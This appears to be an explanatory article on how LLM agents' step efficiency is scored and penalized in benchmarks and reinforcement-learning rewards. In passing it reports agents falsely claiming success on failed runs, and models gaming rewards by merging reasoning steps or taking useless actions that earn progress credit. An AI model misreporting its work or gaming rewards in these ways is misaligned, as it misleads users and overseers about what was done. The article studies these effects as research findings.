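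These three rows are points on a curve of success against the number of steps used. An evaluator can fix the number of steps and report the score, or fix the score and report the number of steps needed to reach it. With either method, the agent that comes out ahead can depend on the point chosen. If one agent solves 60% of tasks in 10 steps and never solves the rest, and another solves 90% but always takes 40 steps, the first scores higher with a limit of 20 steps and the second with a limit of 40. Plotting the whole curve avoids having to choose a point. Each point is best measured with separate runs, because an agent told it has only 20 steps may plan differently from one told it has 40.

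### Averages that include failures

Some studies report the average number of steps over all attempts, successful or not. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports this average for a method that trains agents to track their progress and forget irrelevant history. The paper describes it as the expected number of steps required to complete a task, but the average includes attempts that didn't complete the task, and a quick failure lowers it.

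Results for the word-guessing game Wordle show how misleading a low average step count can be. AgentLM-7B had the lowest average of any model, 2.0 steps, but solved only 4% of the puzzles. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.0 steps and solved 88%. Dividing average steps by the success rate gives 50 steps per success for AgentLM-7B and 4.5 for GPT-4-Turbo.

The same average understates the advantage of PABU itself. Over all eight environments, PABU took 9.5 steps per attempt, 27% fewer than the 13.0 taken by AgentEvol, an earlier method. But PABU also succeeded in 81.0% of attempts, compared with 60.8% for AgentEvol, so it took 45% fewer steps per success (11.7 compared with 21.4). These figures pool all eight environments, so the problem with mixed difficulty described above applies to them.

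Competitions between solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logic and planning problems, have long handled failures differently, by counting each one as a fixed multiple of the time limit. The SAT Competition, for example, uses PAR-2, a "penalized average runtime" in which an unsolved problem counts as twice the limit. Some studies use PAR-10, which counts it as ten times the limit.

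Applied to steps with a budget of 30, PAR-2 would count each failure in the example as 60 steps, twice the budget. The average would be (60 + 60 + 10) / 3, or 43.3, instead of 20. Orak uses a version of this rule for its courtroom game, but counts a failed part as 50 steps, which is one times the budget instead of two.

A penalized average does not reward an agent for failing quickly, since a failure after one step counts the same as one that uses the whole budget. This makes sense in a contest where each program gets one try, but less sense if the user can retry. If both failures in the example had ended after one step, the total would have fallen from 60 steps to 12, but the PAR-2 score would still be 43.3.

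Choosing the multiple means judging how bad a failure is, much as choosing the exponent k means judging how bad slowness is. A higher multiple makes the ranking depend more on the number of successes and less on speed. The penalty also grows with the budget, so results from benchmarks with different budgets aren't comparable.

### Rerunning the games that went badly

The first results for Schema, the harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, used a selective form of the best-attempt rule. Claude Opus 4.8 played all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, then replayed any game on which Opus had scored below 80%, and the higher score counted. The resulting score, announced in July 2026, was 99%. The team applied the same rule to GPT-5.6 Sol, running it first at extra-high reasoning effort and then rerunning the low-scoring games at maximum effort.

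A rule like this raises the average even if the second player is no better than the first. Suppose an agent scores either 60% or 100% on a game, with equal probability. Its average is 80%. If it replays the game once whenever it scores 60% and keeps the better result, its average rises to 90%.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, later published results for each model on its own, without reruns. Their scores for individual games make it possible to calculate what the July rule would have added:

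| First model, then model for reruns | First model alone | With the rerun rule | Second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Fable 5 | 86.1% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, then at maximum | 91.8% | 95.7% | 96.7% |

The rule adds almost 11 points to Opus 4.8's score, so the July result overstated what that model could do. But the result didn't overstate what Schema could do with the best model available, because Fable 5 scored slightly higher by itself. Using a weaker model first may save money if that model is cheaper and can handle most of the games.

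The rule of keeping only the better run leaves out the work in the discarded runs. In the later results, Opus 4.8 scored below 80% on six games. Fable 5 completed those six in 3,452 actions, 78% of the human total of 4,414. Opus had already spent at least 3,467 actions on them, so the two models together used at least 6,919, or 1.57 times the human total. Counting only the better run therefore makes them appear to need fewer actions than people, although their combined total was higher.

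Reporting the best run can also raise a score, even when no explicit rule calls for it. Schema's main result on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, is that GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games at maximum effort. Zeng and colleagues also report an average of 20.3 wins over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the other two runs won 20 games each. The gap was larger at medium effort, where the basic harness won 11 of the same games in the main result but averaged 8.7.

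Some reruns are legitimate, such as those after a server crashes or responds too slowly, because the resulting failure is weak evidence of the agent's ability. *When the harness decides success* (2026), a study of how the harness affects ARC-AGI-3 scores, chose its four games by a rule registered before any run. It also separates the runs that counted from those it repeated because of errors or delays. Rules of this kind don't favor high scores, as long as the fault that triggers a rerun is unrelated to how well the agent was playing.

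### Who notices the failure

Every calculation with retries assumes that someone can tell when an attempt has failed. In Schema's July results, games were replayed based on their benchmark scores. Without those scores, Opus 4.8 would still have been able to detect that it hadn't finished three of the six games in the later results. It completed the other three and scored badly only because it used too many actions, which nobody could have judged without the human action counts.

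Outside a benchmark, there is often no such signal of success. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the agent can't see during a run whether it has earned the reward for success. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop without using its remaining retries. Many of the failed desktop runs that Wei and colleagues examined ended this way, with the agent falsely reporting success.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the signal is worth. They tested a version of Codex with extra training on correct programs:

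| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| 100 attempts, choosing the program the model considered most probable | 44.5% |
| 100 attempts, choosing a program that passed the unit tests | 77.5% |

Making 100 attempts raised the score by almost 40 points when the tests were used to identify a correct program, but by about 7 when the model had to choose one using its own probabilities. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an "oracle" that knows the tests picks the best attempt. Today's models are far better at checking their own code, but the distinction between these two ways of choosing still applies to any task without a reliable test.

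A simple model shows how detection limits the value of retries. Suppose an agent succeeds in a third of its attempts, always recognizes a success, and tries again after every failure it notices. If it notices a share d of its failures, its chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − d))

| Failures noticed | Eventual success |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% |
| All | 100% |

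Pass@k with a large k describes only the last row. An agent that notices half its failures gains much less from unlimited retries, and when it misses a failure, its user receives a wrong result presented as finished. A fair test of retries would let the agent, or whatever checker it will have in real use, decide when to try again. Cost-of-pass has the same weakness, because someone who pays for six attempts by Qwen3-30B-A3B still has to find out which answer, if any, is correct.

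### When a failure costs more than its steps

Summing the steps from all attempts is the right choice when the attempts are part of one job, the agent or its user reliably notices failures, and a failure wastes only steps. Searching for a file or a proof often meets these conditions, because a failed attempt changes nothing and the person paying for the work cares about the total.

If a failure also does damage that someone can repair, the cost of the repair belongs in the sum. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* states that the cost per success must include failed attempts, recovery and the effort of reviewing results. If each failure causes a loss equivalent to L steps, the earlier formula becomes

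expected cost per success = s + ((1 − p) / p) × (f + L)

In the example, if every failure took a person the equivalent of 100 steps to clean up, each success would take 10 + 2 × (25 + 100), or 260 steps instead of 60. An agent that takes 50 extra steps to check its work and always succeeds the first time would then need far fewer steps per success, although a step-discounted score of its single run would be only 0.17.

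DiG-bench shows this trade-off in games that limit both lives and steps. In one game, the player has to work out which strings of letters satisfy a hidden rule. It can test strings without risking a life, but it loses one for each wrong answer in the quiz that follows. Zeng and colleagues report that in one level of this game, Astra with Schema tested 12 strings and revised its theory several times, then answered all eight questions correctly. A step count would give each of the 12 tests the same weight as a wrong answer.

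Across the 21 games at medium effort, Astra lost 34 lives with Schema and 96 with the basic harness. Schema also cost less per completed level, averaging $3.40 compared with $4.00 across three effort settings.

Some actions can't be repaired. In *τ-bench*'s shop, a customer can exchange the items in a delivered order only once. If an agent exchanges the wrong item, a second attempt can't succeed, however many steps it takes. The expected number of steps per success has no meaning here, because p falls to 0 after the first mistake. The benchmark can run the same request repeatedly only because it starts each trial from the same database. A real shop can't be reset, so the first-attempt success rate and the harm done by a failure are what matter for one order. For a long series of orders, pass^k is more informative, since it gives the chance that none of them goes wrong.

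## What the rules reward: the same runs scored under each

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, each with a reference of 10 steps and a budget of 50. Agent A is slow but persistent. It completes nine tasks in 20 steps each and runs out of steps on the tenth. Agent B is quick and gives up easily. It completes six tasks in exactly 10 steps each and quits the other four after 10. These are their scores under six rules:

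| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Linear discount (k = 1) | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |
| Squared discount (k = 2), as in ARC-AGI-3 | 0.225 | 0.60 | B |
| WES, from OSWorld-Human | 0 | 0.48 | B |
| 70/30 sum, from Orak | 0.77 | 0.62 | A |
| Steps per success (fewer is better) | 25.6 | 16.7 | B |

### Why the ranking reverses

The linear discount halves the value of A's successes, so nine of them count as 4.5. To tie B, A would have to finish in 15 steps per task under this rule and in about 12 under the squared rule. With these runs, B leads when the exponent is above about 0.58.

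The failure multiplier in WES reduces A's score to 0, because A's only failure used the whole budget. B's four failures each used a fifth of the budget, so B keeps 80% of its score. If A had also quit its failed run after 10 steps, its WES would have been 0.36, still less than B's.

Under the 70/30 sum, A scores 0.63 for accuracy and 0.14 for speed, while B scores 0.42 and 0.20. The sum counts every failure as 50 steps, so B gains nothing by failing quickly. A has the higher total, and would keep it as long as accuracy made up more than 41% of the weight.

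A used 230 steps for nine successes and B used 100 for six, so B needs fewer steps per success. But if each failure also makes work for a person equivalent to more than 16 steps, A requires less total work per success.

### When one more check pays

The same rules can be applied to a single decision. Suppose an agent has taken a steps, at least as many as the reference r, and has a probability p of having done the task correctly. It can submit now, or use one more step to check its work and raise that probability to q. Under the linear rule, its expected scores are

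submit now: p × r / a

check first: q × r / (a + 1)

The check pays only if q/p is greater than (a + 1)/a. Under the squared rule, q/p must be greater than the square of that ratio. The reference cancels out, so only the number of steps taken so far matters. For an agent with an 80% chance of being right, a check pays if it raises that chance above these values:

| Steps taken so far | Linear | Squared |
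|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.0% | Never pays |
| 10 | 88.0% | 96.8% |
| 20 | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| 50 | 81.6% | 83.2% |

Both rules discourage checking more on short tasks than on long ones. Under the squared rule, an agent that has taken 10 steps should submit without checking if it is more than 83% likely to be right, even if a check would catch and fix every error. Under the linear rule, the threshold is 91%.

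Having to fix errors makes checking even less attractive. Suppose a one-step check finds every error, but fixing an error takes three more steps. If the reference is 10 steps and an agent is 80% likely to be right after 10 steps, its expected score for submitting is 0.80 under either rule. If it checks first, its expected score is 0.87 under the linear rule and 0.76 under the squared one.

A check doesn't lower the score while the agent has still taken fewer steps than the reference solution, because the formula caps efficiency at 1. Benchmark designers could therefore stop penalizing a sensible check by including one in the reference solution.

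If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the linear rule's threshold is also the point at which a check reduces the number of steps per success. The agent needs 10/0.80, or 12.5, steps per success without the check and 11/q with it, which is less than 12.5 when q, the success rate with the check, is above 0.88. In effect, a failure counts only as a wasted attempt under the linear rule. If a failure did damage equivalent to 100 steps, the check would be worth the extra step as soon as it raised the chance of success from 80% to 81%.

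In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied a discount that multiplies the reward by a fixed factor for each extra action. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B 1,000 factual questions, which it could answer from memory or after looking up a source. Looking up a source is worthwhile if the chance of a correct answer afterward, times the factor, is at least the chance of answering correctly from memory.

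A model that never looked anything up answered 22.6% of the questions correctly and scored 0.226, while one that always looked things up answered 57.8% correctly and scored 0.213. The discount was very steep, with factors between 0.1 and 0.65, but the example shows that discounting can rank an agent above another that is right more than twice as often.

To apply such a rule, an agent also needs an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. On these questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. Since its accuracy was low, it must have been far too confident, and a model like that will skip checks that are worthwhile even under the squared rule. After Ding and colleagues corrected the confidence figures using past results, the gap fell to about 3 points.

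### Asking, exploring, packing and quitting

Asking the user a question is a kind of check. If a request has two equally likely meanings, asking doubles the agent's chance of success, which far outweighs the penalty for an extra step. But if one meaning is 90% likely and the agent has already taken 10 steps on a task with a reference of 10, asking raises its expected score from 0.90 to 0.91 under the linear rule and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.83 under the squared rule. The calculation is the same whether a wrong guess results in the wrong font or a deleted folder. It also leaves out the user's time, which is a reason to ask less.

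Exploration has a similar problem, because it uses up steps immediately but helps only later. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (2025) uses a game in which an agent has up to 15 turns to guess a hidden number. A correct guess on turn t earns 100/t points, and the hints become more accurate over time. A success on turn 2 is worth as much as seven successes on turn 14, so an agent that sometimes gets lucky early can outscore one that reliably uses the better hints.

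Packing several operations into one step is the easiest way to raise a step-discounted score. If agent A put two operations into each step, it would finish in 10 steps instead of 20, and its linear score would double from 0.45 to 0.90. Even if it completed only five tasks instead of nine because it acted without intermediate results, its linear score would still rise to 0.50. Under the squared rule, its score would rise from 0.225 to 0.30 even if it completed only three tasks.

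Something like this happens in training. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty for each step of their written reasoning. As training went on, the models began to exploit the reward by merging several steps into one paragraph. An agent that can batch its tool calls could do the same when the penalty is on actions.

Rules differ most sharply on quitting. Suppose agent B stops giving up. It uses its full budget on the four tasks it used to abandon, and completes one of them on step 50:

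| Rule | B quits early | B persists |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Linear discount | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Squared discount | 0.60 | 0.604 |
| WES | 0.48 | 0 |
| 70/30 sum | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Steps per success | 16.7 | 37.1 |

Under a plain discount, a late success still scores higher than quitting, so an agent has no reason to stop while it has budget left and any chance of succeeding. WES falls to 0 because B's three remaining failures now use the whole budget. The seventh success took 160 extra steps, and whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of the task, which none of these rules includes. The rules also give an agent no credit for admitting that it failed instead of falsely reporting success.

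### When the discount becomes a training reward

A step discount can change an agent's behavior if developers apply it in training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds and only success counts, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With a step discount, training reinforces the shortest of these successful attempts and discourages the longest.

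*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers alone. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average number of turns with tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8, which exceeded an estimate of the most calls a correct solution could reasonably need.

Yet according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training systems for language models use no discount, and the effect of discounting on length remains largely unexplored. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when actions have predictable results, the best strategy under a sufficiently mild discount is correct as often as possible, and shorter solutions count only as a tiebreaker between strategies that are correct equally often.

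The two invented agents show how mild a per-step discount must be to favor A, which solves more tasks. If each step multiplies the reward for success by 0.99, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.54. With a factor of 0.95, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.36. The order changes at about 0.96, so a small difference in the factor decides which agent training favors.

### A guessing game and a set of office tasks

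The most favorable result comes from a simple game. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7B model to guess a number from 1 to 50, telling it after each guess whether the hidden number was higher or lower. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time. With a discount, the model learned to do this and converged on about 5.6 turns, which they give as the optimal length. Smaller discount factors, which discount more steeply, led to shorter games.

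Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, found the opposite on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete everyday tasks across simulated apps. One example is moving a wake-up alarm earlier and turning off the others. They trained models of three sizes, each with and without a discount of 0.95 per turn. These are the success rates on the standard test tasks, averaged over three training runs:

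| Model size | No discount | Discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9B | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35B | 78.7% | 65.1% |

The difference at 4B is small enough to be due to chance, but the larger models lost 10 and 13.5 points. A second training method also did worse with the discount at 9B and 35B.

Adding one turn to a run reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%, whatever the agent does in that turn. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in more than 90% of groups with the discount, compared with 5% to 16% without it. The models therefore learned to take fewer turns, even on tasks that needed more.

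The results by difficulty make it possible to check whether the shorter runs at least saved work. The last column of this table gives turns per success, assuming that the average turn counts include failed runs. The figures are for the 9B model, with the result without the discount before the arrow:

| Tasks | Turns | Success | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2% → 88.6% | 17 → 16 |
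| Medium | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7% → 64.8% | 27 → 28 |
| Hard | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4% → 9.8% | 161 → 246 |

On medium and hard tasks, the discounted model took fewer turns per attempt but more per success, so by that second measure the discount did not even save steps, except on easy tasks. The 4B model did better on this measure, using fewer turns per success on easy and medium tasks and about the same number on hard ones.

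The two studies are compatible. In the guessing game, one short strategy works for every number, so a shorter game is always better. AppWorld's tasks differ in how many turns they need, and a model rewarded for brevity may drop necessary turns along with wasted ones. The discount was also steep for runs of this length, since a reward 20 turns away keeps only 36% of its value. A factor of 0.99 might have done much less harm.

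Ding and colleagues report a third outcome, in which a discount helped but the model learned to test first regardless of the penalties. Qwen3-8B had to load data files whose format it didn't know. It could test one feature of the format at a time or try running its code, and each test or run reduced the reward. Training on the discounted reward cut the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 and raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7%. But the model always tested before running any code, even when the penalty for a test was large compared with that for a failed run. When the researchers also supplied estimated probabilities for each format, the model adapted to the penalties and averaged 1.98 tests, with 99.1% accuracy.

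### Limiting the penalty

Some developers limit the penalty so that it can't outweigh success. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one applied to 16 attempts at each task. It affects only successful attempts, and only on tasks where the share of successes is above a set threshold. For a successful attempt, the reward is

reward = 1 − X × m^γ

where m rises from 0 to 1 as the attempt gets longer. The reference length is a chosen percentile of the successful attempts at the same task, measured in tokens instead of steps. The deduction starts once an attempt exceeds the reference by a tolerated margin, and stops growing at X.

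Suppose the margin is 20%, the deduction reaches its maximum of 0.3 at twice the reference length, and γ is 1. An attempt 10% longer than the reference loses nothing, one 60% longer loses 0.15, and one five times as long loses 0.3. As long as the maximum deduction is below one third, agent A's nine successes would still score higher than B's six.

The threshold lets the model explore freely on tasks it usually fails. Ma and colleagues tested a similar safeguard by applying their discount only to groups in which every attempt had succeeded. This cut the loss to 4–5 points for the 9B and 35B models and eliminated it for the 4B model.

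Xiaomi reports that its penalty improves generalization and curbs the growth in tokens. Token use still generally rose during training, while the larger model's score on the programming benchmark DeepSWE increased from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi's controlled comparison of run lengths tests a different component, an AI grader that ranks successful attempts by the quality of their code. Turns and tokens grew rapidly without the grader, and more runs hit the length limit. With the grader, the number of turns stayed roughly stable and scores kept improving. Rewarding precise, minimal changes may control length without penalizing it directly.

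A reference taken from the model's own attempts also becomes stricter during training as successful attempts get shorter. Ye and colleagues avoid this in CARE-PO by fixing a reference number of tool calls for each task beforehand. A language model reduces a successful run to its essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the reference. The reward is success multiplied by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so even a very slow success receives a third of the reward for the fastest. Repeated calls count twice, and any necessary evidence a run never gathered also counts against it, which discourages skipping useful calls.

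The researchers trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA's research questions, five of the six combinations had a higher success rate than the untrained model and used fewer calls. The sixth matched the untrained model's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the 4B and 27B models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls, but the 9B model lost accuracy at both settings.

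Ye and colleagues trained a 27B model with a conventional efficiency reward, and it drifted toward making no tool calls. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), ordinary training on visual tasks, without an efficiency reward, also drove tool use toward zero, but accuracy improved. Models trained without tools from the start ended up less accurate, so the calls had been useful during training even though the finished model rarely made them.

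Papers disagree about whether OTC, a well-known penalty, lowers accuracy. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) says it reduces redundant calls without sacrificing correctness. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC consistently lowered accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. AdaTIR's own penalty, which depends on the difficulty of the problem, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy on a mathematics contest by 6.6 points, a gain of only about two problems out of 30. The paper is also inconsistent about whether OTC was limited to one call or three, so its comparison with OTC is hard to trust. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) takes a middle position, warning that aggressive penalties can make training unstable and that a small fixed budget can cut off valid solutions.

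### Rewarding progress instead of charging for steps

Another way to reduce useless steps is to give credit for useful ones. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, used a separate model to estimate the probability that each step had made progress. They added this credit to GRPO and trained a 1.5B model on text-based household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms the model had seen in training, and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. The agents also reached the goal in fewer steps, although the reward did not penalize length.

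The agent's success depended heavily on where the credit came from. In a shorter experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced the separate model with a simple rule that gave each step 1 point unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to look around, examine objects and list what it was carrying, which earned points but did nothing for the task. Success in familiar rooms ended at 11.4%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO at the same stage and 72.1% with the separate model's credit. Each figure comes from one training run, but the differences are large.

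A small penalty can work, however. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two agents that had to find objects and were identical except that one received an extra penalty, weighted at 1/40 of the reward for success. Only 37.0% of that agent's steps merely repeated an earlier observation, compared with 59.3% of the other's, and it succeeded considerably more often. It began exploring more broadly before its success rate rose, which suggests that better searching caused the improvement.

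Giving credit for progress can also train the wrong behavior. On a simulated shopping site, the untrained agent in Fan and colleagues' study usually bought the wrong product, so purchases received little credit and searches received a lot. When the researchers compared every step with the average of all steps, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. They fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, which raised success to 72.2%, from 59.1% under ordinary GRPO.
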